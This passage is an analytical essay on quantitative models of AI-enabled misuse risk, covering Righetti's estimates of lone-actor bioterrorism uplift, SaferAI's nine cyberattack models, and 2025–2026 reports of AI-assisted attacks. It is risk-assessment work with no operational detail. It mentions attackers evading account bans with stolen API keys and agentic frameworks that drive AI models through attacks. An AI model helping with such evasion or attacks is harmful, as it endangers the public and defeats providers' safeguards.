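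The model covers attacks by one to five people acting without orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. It counts only attacks that start an epidemic, defined as more than 10,000 extra deaths within three years. No such attack has happened, so the estimates of people's willingness to attack and their chance of success rest on indirect evidence.

### Three groups of people

Righetti sorts potential attackers by education and multiplies five terms for each group:

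*yearly chance of an epidemic ≈ the sum over groups of (people × share who succeed in the laboratory × share of those who succeed outside it × willingness rate × chance that an attack starts an epidemic)*

The first three terms give the capable population. A person counts as willing if they would spend at least a month on an attack in a given year. The table shows the rounded values from Righetti's summary, and an arrow marks each value that changes with AI. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

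| | PhDs in laboratory biology | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Succeed in the laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Succeed outside it | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Willing each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attack starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The groups include only people of working age who could afford to try. Righetti estimated their sizes by scaling up American data on degrees and wealth, and considers these figures among the best-supported in the model. The third row covers everything besides the laboratory work, including avoiding the police. The summary labels it as people who would be "caught or stopped", but in the text and the calculations it is the share who succeed.

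In the AI scenario, Righetti's proposed trial of graduates finds a gain of ten percentage points, which is enough to raise concern, and a panel of judges rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Righetti assumes that nobody has added further safeguards.

The rise from 1% to 11% among STEM graduates comes from the trial, but the other changes are Righetti's own judgement. PhDs become twice as likely to succeed in the laboratory. The other two groups become twice as willing to try, because knowing that AI improves their chances may encourage them. The share who succeed outside the laboratory stays the same, because Righetti expects two effects to cancel out. AI would help with planning, but the people who reached that stage would be less exceptional than the few who can reach it now.

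### From 89,000 capable people to 981,000

Righetti ran simulations over the full range of each estimate. The table gives the median results with 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 90% probability. It also gives the medians for six biosecurity experts who reviewed the model and for all eleven reviewers, including five superforecasters.

| | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
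| Capable people, Righetti | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Capable people, six experts | 75,000 (20,000–238,000) | 350,000 (50,000–850,000) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Yearly chance, six experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
| Yearly chance, all eleven reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

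In Righetti's estimate, the number of capable people grows elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups less willing to attack. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra deaths at about $100 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

The baseline and with-AI ranges are so wide that they overlap. The top of Righetti's baseline range, 1.4%, is higher than the median with AI. The reviewers also disagreed widely, and some gave ranges for the same quantity that didn't overlap.

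The reviewers' medians only weakly support Righetti's figures, because the reviewers read a draft containing those figures before giving their own. The 46 experts and 22 superforecasters in a separate survey by the Forecasting Research Institute had not seen the model, and their median on roughly comparable questions rose from 0.3% to about 2%. Their answers may be higher partly because the questions also covered laboratory accidents.

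Expected deaths depend on how dangerous the virus is as well as on the number of capable people. In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI also helps attackers identify more dangerous viruses. The capable population stays at 981,000 and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year.

### Whose attacks make up the increase

The figures below show what each group contributes, calculated by multiplying the point values in the first table. They don't exactly match the published medians, which come from Righetti's simulations.

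| Who the assessor counts | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| PhDs only | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| All groups, willingness unchanged | 0.17% | 0.81% |
| All groups, non-PhDs twice as willing | 0.17% | 1.38% |

An assessor who considered only PhDs would conclude that AI doubles the risk. With all the groups and Righetti's change in willingness included, the risk grows about eightfold, so the assessor would have captured only a tenth of the increase. Adding the other groups at their old willingness rates would capture a little over half.

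Fewer than one in a thousand people in the model have PhDs, but they account for about 70% of the baseline risk, so leaving out everyone else is a tolerable simplification before AI. With AI, their share of the risk falls to about 18%.

Even the estimate for PhDs includes newly capable people, since the number of capable PhDs doubles from about 20,000 to 40,000. In this scenario, AI adds risk only by increasing the number of capable people or the number of willing people. An assessor who held both numbers fixed would find no increase in risk.

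These results change somewhat with the inputs. Righetti's detailed tables list the share of non-PhDs who succeed outside the laboratory as 26%, not 33%. With the lower figure, the totals for all groups are 0.16% at baseline, 0.69% with AI and unchanged willingness, and 1.14% with AI and doubled willingness.

The assumption that every group is equally dangerous has a larger effect. Righetti gives all three groups the same chance of starting an epidemic and the same average number of deaths per epidemic. Some reviewers expected that PhDs could do hundreds of times more harm than STEM graduates. If epidemics started by non-PhDs killed a hundredth as many people on average, non-PhDs would account for less than 5% of expected deaths with AI, instead of more than 80%. Leaving them out would then barely change the estimate of expected deaths, although it would still omit most of the epidemics.

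### How long would attackers keep trying?

Success in the laboratory depends partly on patience. Righetti assumes that half of would-be attackers drop out each time the length of the effort doubles. If everyone puts in at least a month, then

*share still trying after t months = 1 / t*

This is the source of the estimates that a third would last three months and 8% would last a year. The 8% figure could be anywhere from 2% to 30%.

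Rose Hadshar, who did much of this analysis for Righetti, examined 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 14 plots by lone attackers who mostly used explosives. At least 23% of the first set lasted a year, compared with 7% of the second. Many plots ended in arrest, so some of the plotters might have continued longer. But people who lose interest after a few weeks rarely appear in records of plots, which makes attackers look more persistent than they are. As a rough check, Righetti also looked at how quickly people abandon diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses.

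At present, novices would need to be unusually persistent to succeed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median respondent gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of laboratory success after three months, 3.5% after six months, and 7% after a year. Righetti calculates that people who last at least a year account for 63% of the group's total chance of success, although fewer than a tenth of those who start would last that long.

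AI could therefore enable many attackers just by saving time. In an example from Righetti, ten people are willing to work for a month, and two of them would work for three. One month's work gives each person a 10% chance of success, and three months' work gives 50%, so the expected number of successes is 1.8. If AI lets everyone fit three months' work into one, all ten have a 50% chance and the expected number rises to five, even though nobody has become more determined or more willing to attack.

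The persistence estimate also suggests that the AI scenario may be too pessimistic. Righetti adds the trial's full ten percentage points to the success rate of STEM graduates, but the trial lasts three months and rewards participants for succeeding. Only a third of would-be attackers would keep going that long. If AI added ten points for that third and nothing for the rest, the group's success rate would rise by about three points, and STEM graduates would contribute 0.33% to the yearly chance of an epidemic instead of 0.87%. The true figure is probably in between, since people who continued beyond three months might gain more than ten points, and early progress might persuade others not to give up.

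### The dispute over motive

Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed agreed that very few people want to start an epidemic. They disagreed about how few, and about whether the number would stay low if success became easier.

There are good reasons to expect the number of people who attempt bioterrorism to stay low. Most terrorists want attention for a cause more than the highest possible death toll, and a bomb attracts attention with much less work. A contagious disease could also kill the attackers' own supporters, which may be why al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the bioengineer Drew Endy describes an inherited cultural prohibition on biological weapons as a separate obstacle from lack of skill. An AI system that taught laboratory skills would not remove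 that prohibition.

Past attempts may be few because success seemed out of reach. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* treats threat as a combination of intent and capability, and uses a database that contained 107 bioterrorist incidents in 2017. Such records leave out people who wanted to cause an epidemic but thought it impossible. Some of Righetti's interviewees thought the cult Aum Shinrikyo and the bomber Ted Kaczynski might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been available to them. A lone attacker also has fewer allies to worry about harming.

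Records may miss serious attempts too. Public sources list about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it. If attempts to cause epidemics go unreported as often, a willingness rate based on public cases could be thirty times too low.

Righetti sets the willingness of STEM graduates at 0.03 per million a year, or about one in 33 million. This is between 0.01 per million, based on known attempts to obtain biological and similar weapons, and 0.1 per million, based on plots to assassinate US presidents. An appendix on the same question gives one in a billion, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion.

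Whether newcomers matter depends largely on which of these rates is used. If everyone without a PhD had a willingness rate of one in a billion, the point values would give a total risk of 0.12% at baseline and 0.27% with AI. People with PhDs would account for more than 80% of the increase, so an assessor could ignore the other 220 million people with little effect on the estimate.

The evidence is also weak on whether experts are more willing than novices to attack. Righetti gives PhDs a rate ten times that of STEM graduates, partly because PhDs are more aware that such an attack is possible. The main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was a professional anthrax researcher. This is some evidence against Schneier's view that long training instils restraint, but only one case. Four reviewers thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, and two argued the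 opposite.

Willingness may also change from year to year. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and some studies find that media coverage of mass shootings inspires imitators. But publicity doesn't always have this effect. The Covid-19 pandemic did not seem to make ISIS or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons.

### Linking success to willingness

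If past attackers avoided viruses because they expected to fail, their willingness to try depended on how likely they thought they were to succeed. Righetti compares two people. One thinks an attack would take a year and have a 1% chance of success, while the other thinks it would take three months and have a 20% chance. The second person seems more likely to try, so Righetti suggests that future models formally link success and willingness.

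The model multiplies the two terms, so ignoring the link between them can make its estimate much too low. In one test, Righetti raised only the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates, to 10%, and expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. With only their willingness raised, to one per million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. Raising both gave more than 100,000.

The model has no such link, so Righetti had to choose the doubling of willingness by hand. One reviewer considered a similar increase but rejected it as too speculative, and two others raised the same concern. Another reviewer expected willingness to rise in every group, perhaps most among STEM graduates.

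A simple link could take the following form:

*new willingness = old willingness × (new success rate / old success rate)<sup>e</sup>*

The exponent *e* measures how strongly people respond to better odds. At zero they don't respond at all, and at one their willingness rises in proportion to their chance of success. Righetti's assumption that willingness doubles when the success rate of STEM graduates rises elevenfold corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3. The table applies the formula to all three groups, including PhDs, using the model's point values.

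| Exponent *e* | Yearly chance of an epidemic with AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% |
| 1 | Over 6% |

The exponents are illustrative, and a rate based on a handful of past attempts is little evidence of which is right. But an explicit link between willingness and the chance of success would at least show what an assessor had assumed. An assessor who kept willingness fixed would have to defend an exponent of zero, which means people are no more likely to attempt an attack when their chance of success is eleven times higher.

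A better version of the model would use the chance of success that people think they have. Exaggerated claims about AI could persuade more people to try without making them more capable, and most of them would fail. A real improvement in AI that few people had heard about would at first help mainly those who were already trying. Expectations probably affect persistence too, since people who believe they are close to succeeding have more reason to continue. Righetti uses the same drop-out rate for every group but suggests that PhDs may persist longer because they expect to do better.

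### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020) studied a more general version of this problem in *Who Should We Fear More*. They asked whether a harmful biological release was more likely to come from one of a few powerful actors, such as governments, or from one of many weak ones, such as amateur biologists. In their model, an actor has to complete a chain of steps. More powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step, but the number of actors falls steeply as power increases.

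Sandberg and Nelson find that a biological attack would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. This can change quickly when an attack requires fewer steps. In the invented example below, 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of completing any one step, and ten strong actors each have a 90% chance.

| Steps | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by strong actors |
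|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

With five steps, weak actors cause less than 2% of the successes, but they would cause more than half if AI removed two of the steps. Righetti's model shows a similar shift from PhDs to non-PhDs, although in that model AI makes the laboratory work easier instead of removing it.

When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits success the most. If the weak actors had a one-in-a-million chance of completing one step, 10,000 of them would have only 0.01 expected successes, even if AI made every other step certain. But many of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that any single step blocks every attempt. They described several imperfect barriers, so weakening more than one at once would raise the risk much more than weakening each alone.

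In a reply, Montague (2023) reads Sandberg and Nelson as arguing that weak actors, as a class, pose most of the danger. Their abstract claims only that weak actors can overtake strong ones as the number of steps falls. Montague also notes their caveat that one very difficult step could overturn their conclusion. Righetti quotes Montague's view that lone attackers "do not have the resources" and that small ideological organisations are the more relevant threat.

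This objection applies to Righetti's model only if attackers lack something AI can't supply. AI can replace some expert advice but not money or equipment. Righetti's groups already exclude people who couldn't afford to try, though one reviewer still expected cost and access to materials to limit how much AI could add. Another reviewer thought Righetti had excluded too many people, since an attacker might be able to borrow the money.

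Concentrating on lone attackers also leaves out other biological risks. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) distinguishes diffusion, where more people gain existing abilities, from amplification, where sophisticated actors can do more. Righetti's model mainly covers diffusion, and Righetti suggests treating its results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI* (2026) argues that the whole field pays too much attention to the lone virus terrorist.

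Warnings about amateur biologists also predate current AI. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, published in 2014, lists as a "myth" the claim that the growth of do-it-yourself biology could offer terrorists useful knowledge, tools and equipment. It quotes a 2008 article that imagined practically anyone of average intelligence creating new organisms in a garage. No lone attacker has caused an epidemic since 2014, but this is weak evidence that the warnings were wrong, because at Righetti's baseline rate of 0.15% a year, the chance of such an epidemic by 2026 was less than 2%.

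## Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Unlike would-be bioterrorists, cybercriminals attack every day and leave records. Researchers at SaferAI used such records to estimate how many attackers carry out particular kinds of cyberattack, and then asked how AI would change the numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, present nine models, each of which calculates

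*expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers and the number of attempts separately because AI could both make attacks more attractive and make each attacker faster. But the number of attackers is still a single figure that combines the size of the group, the share who are capable and the share who are willing. If it rises, the models don't show whether more people have become able to attack or more of those already able have decided to.

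### Scenarios and tiers

The models sort attackers by a RAND scale of "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. OC1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. OC2 is one to three people with about $10,000, and OC3 is about ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million. OC4 covers leading cyber-capable institutions, and OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

| Attack | Tier | Target |
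|---|---|---|
| Phishing to redirect invoice payments | OC1 | Smaller firms and regional banks |
| Data theft and extortion with bought passwords | OC2 | Smaller organisations with sensitive data |
| Phishing to steal and sell network access | OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms |
| DDoS attack, sometimes with a ransom demand | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies |
| Ransomware through a software flaw | OC3 | Firms with 75–250 employees |
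| Ransomware through a software flaw | OC3 | Firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion |
| Sabotage of a power network | OC4 | A regional utility |
| Sabotage of a power network | OC4 | A utility serving several US states |
| Espionage with malware that rewrites itself | OC5 | A large weapons and aerospace contractor |

### From benchmark scores to attacker numbers

To connect AI ability to these factors, the researchers used two sets of hacking tests. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench contains real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty, then asked experts to estimate each factor's value if a given task were the hardest that an AI system could reliably solve. They used BountyBench for the number of attackers because its tasks resemble the early steps of an attack.

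The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine of them answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware against small firms. Each considered ten factors at five levels of AI ability. They then discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters and revised them.

This took too much work to repeat, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers simulated experts with the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it five personas, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

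The study compares the baseline with the best AI available in October 2025 and with a hypothetical system that can solve every task in both benchmarks. Real systems were hard to place on this scale. OpenAI's o3 had solved five BountyBench tasks, including the one ranked 41st of 47 in difficulty, but had failed many easier ones. The researchers treated it as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks.

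AI systems have since become much better at exploiting flaws, so the hypothetical level is probably the better guide to late 2026. At both levels, the models assume that attackers have full use of the AI and that defences don't improve. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, though they think comparisons between factors and scenarios can help set priorities.

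### Where the baseline of ten attackers comes from

For ransomware against small firms, an "attacker" is a gang of about ten people that works as an affiliate. The researchers estimated the number of such gangs by starting with all affiliates and removing those outside the scenario.

| Who remains | Share kept | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All ransomware affiliates | – | 700 |
| Gangs of about ten people | About a third | 200 |
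| Those that attack firms of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Those that both encrypt and steal data | 40% | 32 |
| Those that break in through a software flaw | 29% | About 10 |

The total of 700 is close to the 780 or so that LockBit's share of attacks implies, but both figures rely on LockBit's records. The 700 also covers the affiliates of only eight ransomware services, although the researchers think about 80 were active. They give a range of 1 to 40 for the final number.

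The last two steps treat shares of attacks as shares of gangs. About 29% of ransomware attacks begin with a software flaw, but one gang may use several ways of breaking in. If all 32 gangs exploited flaws in 29% of their attacks, the number of attacks would be about the same, but the model should have 32 attackers who each make fewer attempts. This change would triple the number of attackers but hardly affect the total damage.

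The researchers estimate that each gang makes 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim about $815,000. Ten gangs would therefore do about $100 million of damage a year.

### Volume uplift and each factor's share

Murray and colleagues measure the growth in attacks as

*volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) / (attackers × attempts per attacker, without AI)*

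Efficacy uplift is the same kind of ratio for the chance of success. Volume uplift alone doesn't distinguish new attackers from busier ones.

To separate the factors, the researchers use Shapley values, a method for dividing a joint result among its causes. It introduces the changes one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one adds. In a product, the dollars that a change adds depend on the order, because doubling the number of attackers does more damage if their chance of success has already doubled. The researchers avoid this problem by using the logarithm of the damage. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so each factor adds the same amount in any order:

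*factor's share = log(value with AI / value without AI) / sum of the sizes of these logarithms for all factors*

A factor that falls gets a negative share.

The table applies this formula to ransomware against small firms, using the simulated experts' most likely values for an AI system that solves both benchmarks. The published shares use averages instead, so the table's figures are only approximate.

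| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 17.7 | 1.77 | 34% |
| Attempts per gang | 200 | 250 | 1.25 | 13% |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 13% | 2.07 | 44% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $947,000 | 1.16 | 9% |

Volume uplift is 1.77 × 1.25, or about 2.2, and most of it comes from additional gangs. Total damage rises 5.3 times.

An assessor who held the number of gangs at ten would miss more than half of the added damage, even though growth in the number of gangs has a Shapley share of only 34%. The estimated damage would triple, an increase of 200% instead of 430%. The estimate would leave out everything the additional gangs do, including the damage that comes from their higher success rate and more damaging attacks. Shapley shares are useful for ranking the factors, but they understate how much damage an estimate misses when it leaves out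 a growing factor.

### What happened to attacker numbers

No single factor drives the increase across the nine scenarios. The number of attackers matters a great deal in some and little in others. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest cause, partly because the simulated experts expected more attempts to raise an attacker's risk of detection. Volume uplift is largest for invoice phishing and data theft, which involve attackers from the two lowest tiers. But total damage doesn't consistently grow more for weak attackers than for strong ones.

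With the AI available in October 2025, estimated damage rises in seven scenarios and falls in two: espionage and ransomware against large firms. According to the simulated experts, AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

The falls may also come partly from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities, the researchers calculate an average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose a baseline runs from 1 to 40 attackers, with 10 most likely, which gives an average of 13.5. If a simulated expert then predicts that 12 attackers is most likely with AI, in a narrow range from 8 to 16, the average is 12. The model records a decrease even though the expert's most likely number is higher than the baseline's. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that overly narrow ranges lowered some of their results.

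The two ransomware scenarios test whether AI helps the same kind of gang attack bigger victims. The number of gangs attacking small firms rises with AI, while the number attacking large firms barely changes. This could mean that better-defended companies remain too difficult for newcomers, but the evidence is weak because no human expert estimated how AI would affect attacks on large firms. For the power companies, by contrast, the number of attackers grows more for the large utility than for the small one as AI improves from the 2025 level to the hypothetical level, but the number of successful attacks grows less.

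### Why experts disagreed about attacker numbers

The nine human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about chances of success. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no fixed limit.

They also disagreed about what keeps people out of ransomware. Some argued that the hardest barrier is finding a service willing to accept a newcomer, and perhaps raising a large deposit, rather than technical skill. Others expected newcomers to use old ransomware code without joining a service, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. Sceptics replied that victims take a threat seriously only if it comes from a well-known gang. Another suggestion was that existing gangs could raise the number without any newcomers, by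 turning to small firms or by starting to steal data as well as encrypt it.

The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human experts' by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Three of the four factors are quantities, so if all three were 70% too low, estimated damage would be 97% too low. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the humans expected AI to increase damage much more, in some cases over ten times as much.

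Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. If the humans are closer, the other eight models probably undercount the attackers AI adds, and Murray and colleagues say the simulated estimates of total risk may be systematically too low.

Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert reviewer would notice false figures in a baseline. After warning the reviewer that some values might be false, they changed three of twelve probabilities and rewrote the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging for the probabilities, but the test didn't include a false number of attackers, which is harder to check.

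### Moving up a tier

A person who becomes more capable with AI may move from one scenario to another, but the researchers estimate each scenario separately. Suppose AI lets 50 lone data thieves form five ransomware gangs of ten. The ransomware model gains five attackers, one for each gang, but no rule removes the 50 people from the data-theft model.

Double counting of this kind may not distort the damage estimate much. At the baseline rate, each gang does about $10 million of damage a year, so the five gangs add $50 million. If each of the 50 thieves had previously done $100,000 of damage a year, the true increase is $45 million, and adding the two models overstates it by about 11%. A head count would be much further off, because it would include all 50 twice.

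Attackers can also change scenarios without becoming more capable. The baseline leaves out 70 gangs in the same tier that attack the same small firms by other methods. If AI made software flaws easier to exploit and 11% of those gangs switched to exploiting them, they would account for the whole rise from 10 to 17.7, a 77% increase in attackers with no new criminals. Damage from this type of attack would grow, but some of it would replace damage the gangs were already doing in other ways.

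The opposite error is possible too. RAND's tiers depend on skill, staff and money, but AI may increase a person's ability without adding staff or money. A lone hobbyist whose AI system does the work of a ten-person gang has OC3 ability with OC1 resources, and none of the nine scenarios clearly includes such a person. If one in 10,000 of the world's roughly one million hobbyist hackers reached that level and chose ransomware, there would be 100 new attackers in a scenario that starts with ten. Experts estimating growth from a baseline of ten could easily miss them, because the number of hobbyists doesn't depend on the number of existing gangs.

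An attack that nobody in a tier currently carries out is even harder to model. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. The baseline has no attackers and no attempts, so calculating volume uplift would mean dividing by zero. The researchers say that estimating how many attackers would appear is a different problem from estimating how much an existing number would grow. Their nine models address only growth, although attackers appearing where there were none may matter more if AI lets amateurs carry out attacks they couldn't before.

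For these reasons, adding the nine results together doesn't give AI's total effect on cybercrime. The researchers chose narrow scenarios because experts find them easier to estimate, and they say that covering much more of that total would take many more models.

### Would higher profits attract more attackers?

The models also treat the four factors as independent. In an online discussion of the work, a critic argued that this leaves out effects that could each change the total enormously. Attacks might rise steeply once they became very profitable, and defenders would spend more on security if their losses grew. The critic thought it would be more accurate to describe an AI system to experts and ask them directly how much damage to expect, since they could account for such effects without a formula.

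SaferAI's researchers agreed that the effects are real and that the models' biggest drawback is probably that they are static. They defended narrow questions, saying that experts find them easier to answer and are more likely to interpret them the same way. Separating the factors also shows where the risk comes from. The researchers could link the factors mathematically, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might make the model worse.

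The critic wasn't persuaded, arguing that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about total damage, they must disagree about how to combine the answers, and that a formula the modellers chose hides that disagreement. The researchers replied that such experts may be imagining different scenarios. They hope to use both methods and compare the results.

SaferAI's figures show why the link between profit and entry matters. Each gang in the baseline collects about $2.1 million a year in ransom, which leaves perhaps $150,000 per member after costs, compared with the roughly $30,000 that SaferAI assumes a Russian cybersecurity specialist earns. With the AI values in the table, a gang's income nearly triples to about $6 million, yet the number of gangs rises by only 77%.

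That increase isn't necessarily too low. If money alone attracted people to ransomware, many more specialists would presumably have joined already, so something else must be keeping them out, such as fear of arrest or the difficulty of finding trustworthy partners. AI might not remove those obstacles. But a shortage of victims is unlikely to limit entry. The researchers count tens of millions of small and medium-sized firms worldwide, many of them slow to install patches, so ransomware gangs compete for victims much less than phishers do.

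Direct questions can also produce bad estimates, such as the implausibly high damage figures in the worm survey. Asking both ways would at least reveal cases in which experts expect many more attackers than the formula allows for.

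## AI-assisted attacks reported in 2025 and 2026

SaferAI's experts had to guess how many more people would carry out cyberattacks with AI help. By the end of 2026, AI companies and security agencies had published many accounts of real attacks. These accounts leave little doubt that attackers of every kind now use AI and that AI-assisted attacks are increasing. They are much weaker evidence on whether newly enabled attackers caused the increase, since existing attackers could have caused it by carrying out more attacks.

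### A study of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using its Claude models in malicious cyber activity. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm the user requested, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

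Guru and colleagues conclude that more attackers are using AI and that their activity has become riskier. The percentages are relevant only to the second claim. The study doesn't include the total number of accounts Anthropic banned in each half of the year, and the share of risky accounts could rise even if that total fell.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean an attack took place. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding tool and accidentally produces a dangerous exploit. Adding the three parts of the score gives this user a positive total, whereas multiplying them would give zero because the user intended no harm. The positive total is useful to a company deciding which accounts to investigate, but in a forecast of harm, someone who will never attack should count as zero. The score also includes the model's contribution, so scores may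 have risen partly because Claude improved during the year.

Better detection alone could have produced the whole increase, and Guru and colleagues accept that it may have contributed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) came out in August, near the middle of the study period. It describes new methods for detecting malware development and a classifier, then unfinished, for large-scale data extortion.

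An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 1,200 low-risk and 600 higher-risk attackers use Claude all year, and anyone Anthropic bans returns with a new account. At first Anthropic catches a fifth of each group, so it bans 240 low-risk and 120 higher-risk accounts. New detection methods then catch half of the higher-risk group, while Anthropic still catches a fifth of the low-risk group. It now bans 300 higher-risk accounts, and their share of all bans rises from a third to 56%, although nobody has started or stopped attacking.

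The study contains some evidence that behaviour changed. Guru and colleagues report that more people with low or medium skill used Claude during live attacks, having previously used it mainly to prepare. Requests related to finding accounts on a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while requests related to developing malware and other tools fell by 12%. But the median account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Existing users moving from preparing attacks to carrying them out would explain this pattern at least as well as new users would.

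Users' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers*. One would expect this if AI let unskilled people do much of what experts do. However, Anthropic judged skill largely from activity on its own platforms, where an expert who delegates routine work to Claude could easily look like a beginner.

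### Why banned accounts can't be used to count newcomers

Even a complete list of bans would be a poor measure of how many people attack, because the number of bans depends on four things:

*accounts banned = attackers × share who use the company's models × accounts per attacker × share of accounts caught*

If bans doubled, any of the four could have changed. Attackers can move from one company's models to another's, or to models they run themselves. A banned attacker can also open several new accounts, and each one the company finds adds to the ban total.

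Some attackers have no account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist, a hacker with political aims, who used Claude for a month only through access keys stolen from legitimate customers. The hacktivist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners. Other criminals steal such keys and sell them to resellers, who use each key until it stops working. One compromised customer account could therefore serve many attackers.

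The 832 accounts are also only some of those Anthropic banned, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques involved. Someone who asks for help with one attack, gets a refusal and gives up leaves little to classify, so the sample probably omits the least committed newcomers. Those people might add little harm, but an assessor estimating how many people try an attack would need to count them.

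### The rise in autumn 2026

Government agencies expected AI to bring in new attackers. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. The NCSC's *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI* attributed this partly to AI lowering the barrier to entry for novice criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists.

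In early November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Software companies were fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

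Reports of incidents may have taken a few weeks to reach the agency. But both statements could also be true if many existing attackers had switched to AI tools without attacking more often, which would raise the count of AI-assisted attacks but not the total.

The NCSC attributes the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI models through the stages of an attack with little human help. These frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than people working without them, and they cost little to run. They are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, so reported attacks may have risen more than actual ones. The agency found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that the United States, Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued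 similar alerts about familiar attacks that had become faster and reached further.

The lack of novel techniques is not evidence that newcomers were absent. DDoS-for-hire services also relied on well-known techniques, yet most of their customers were probably newly enabled attackers.

### Who is using ARTEX?

ARTEX, a free program for testing a network's defences by attacking it, was the framework that worried agencies most. According to an FBI alert from November, reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), criminals were using it by August. In some attacks, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people.

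The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once. The alert describes the program's actual users only as a "variety" of malicious actors. Martin reports that they include both criminals and state-sponsored groups.

ARTEX's developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but copies and a commercial version remained available, much as Schneier predicted in 1998 for attack programs that anyone can copy. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were visible on the internet at some point between June and 24 November. About 90% first appeared after the developer removed the program.

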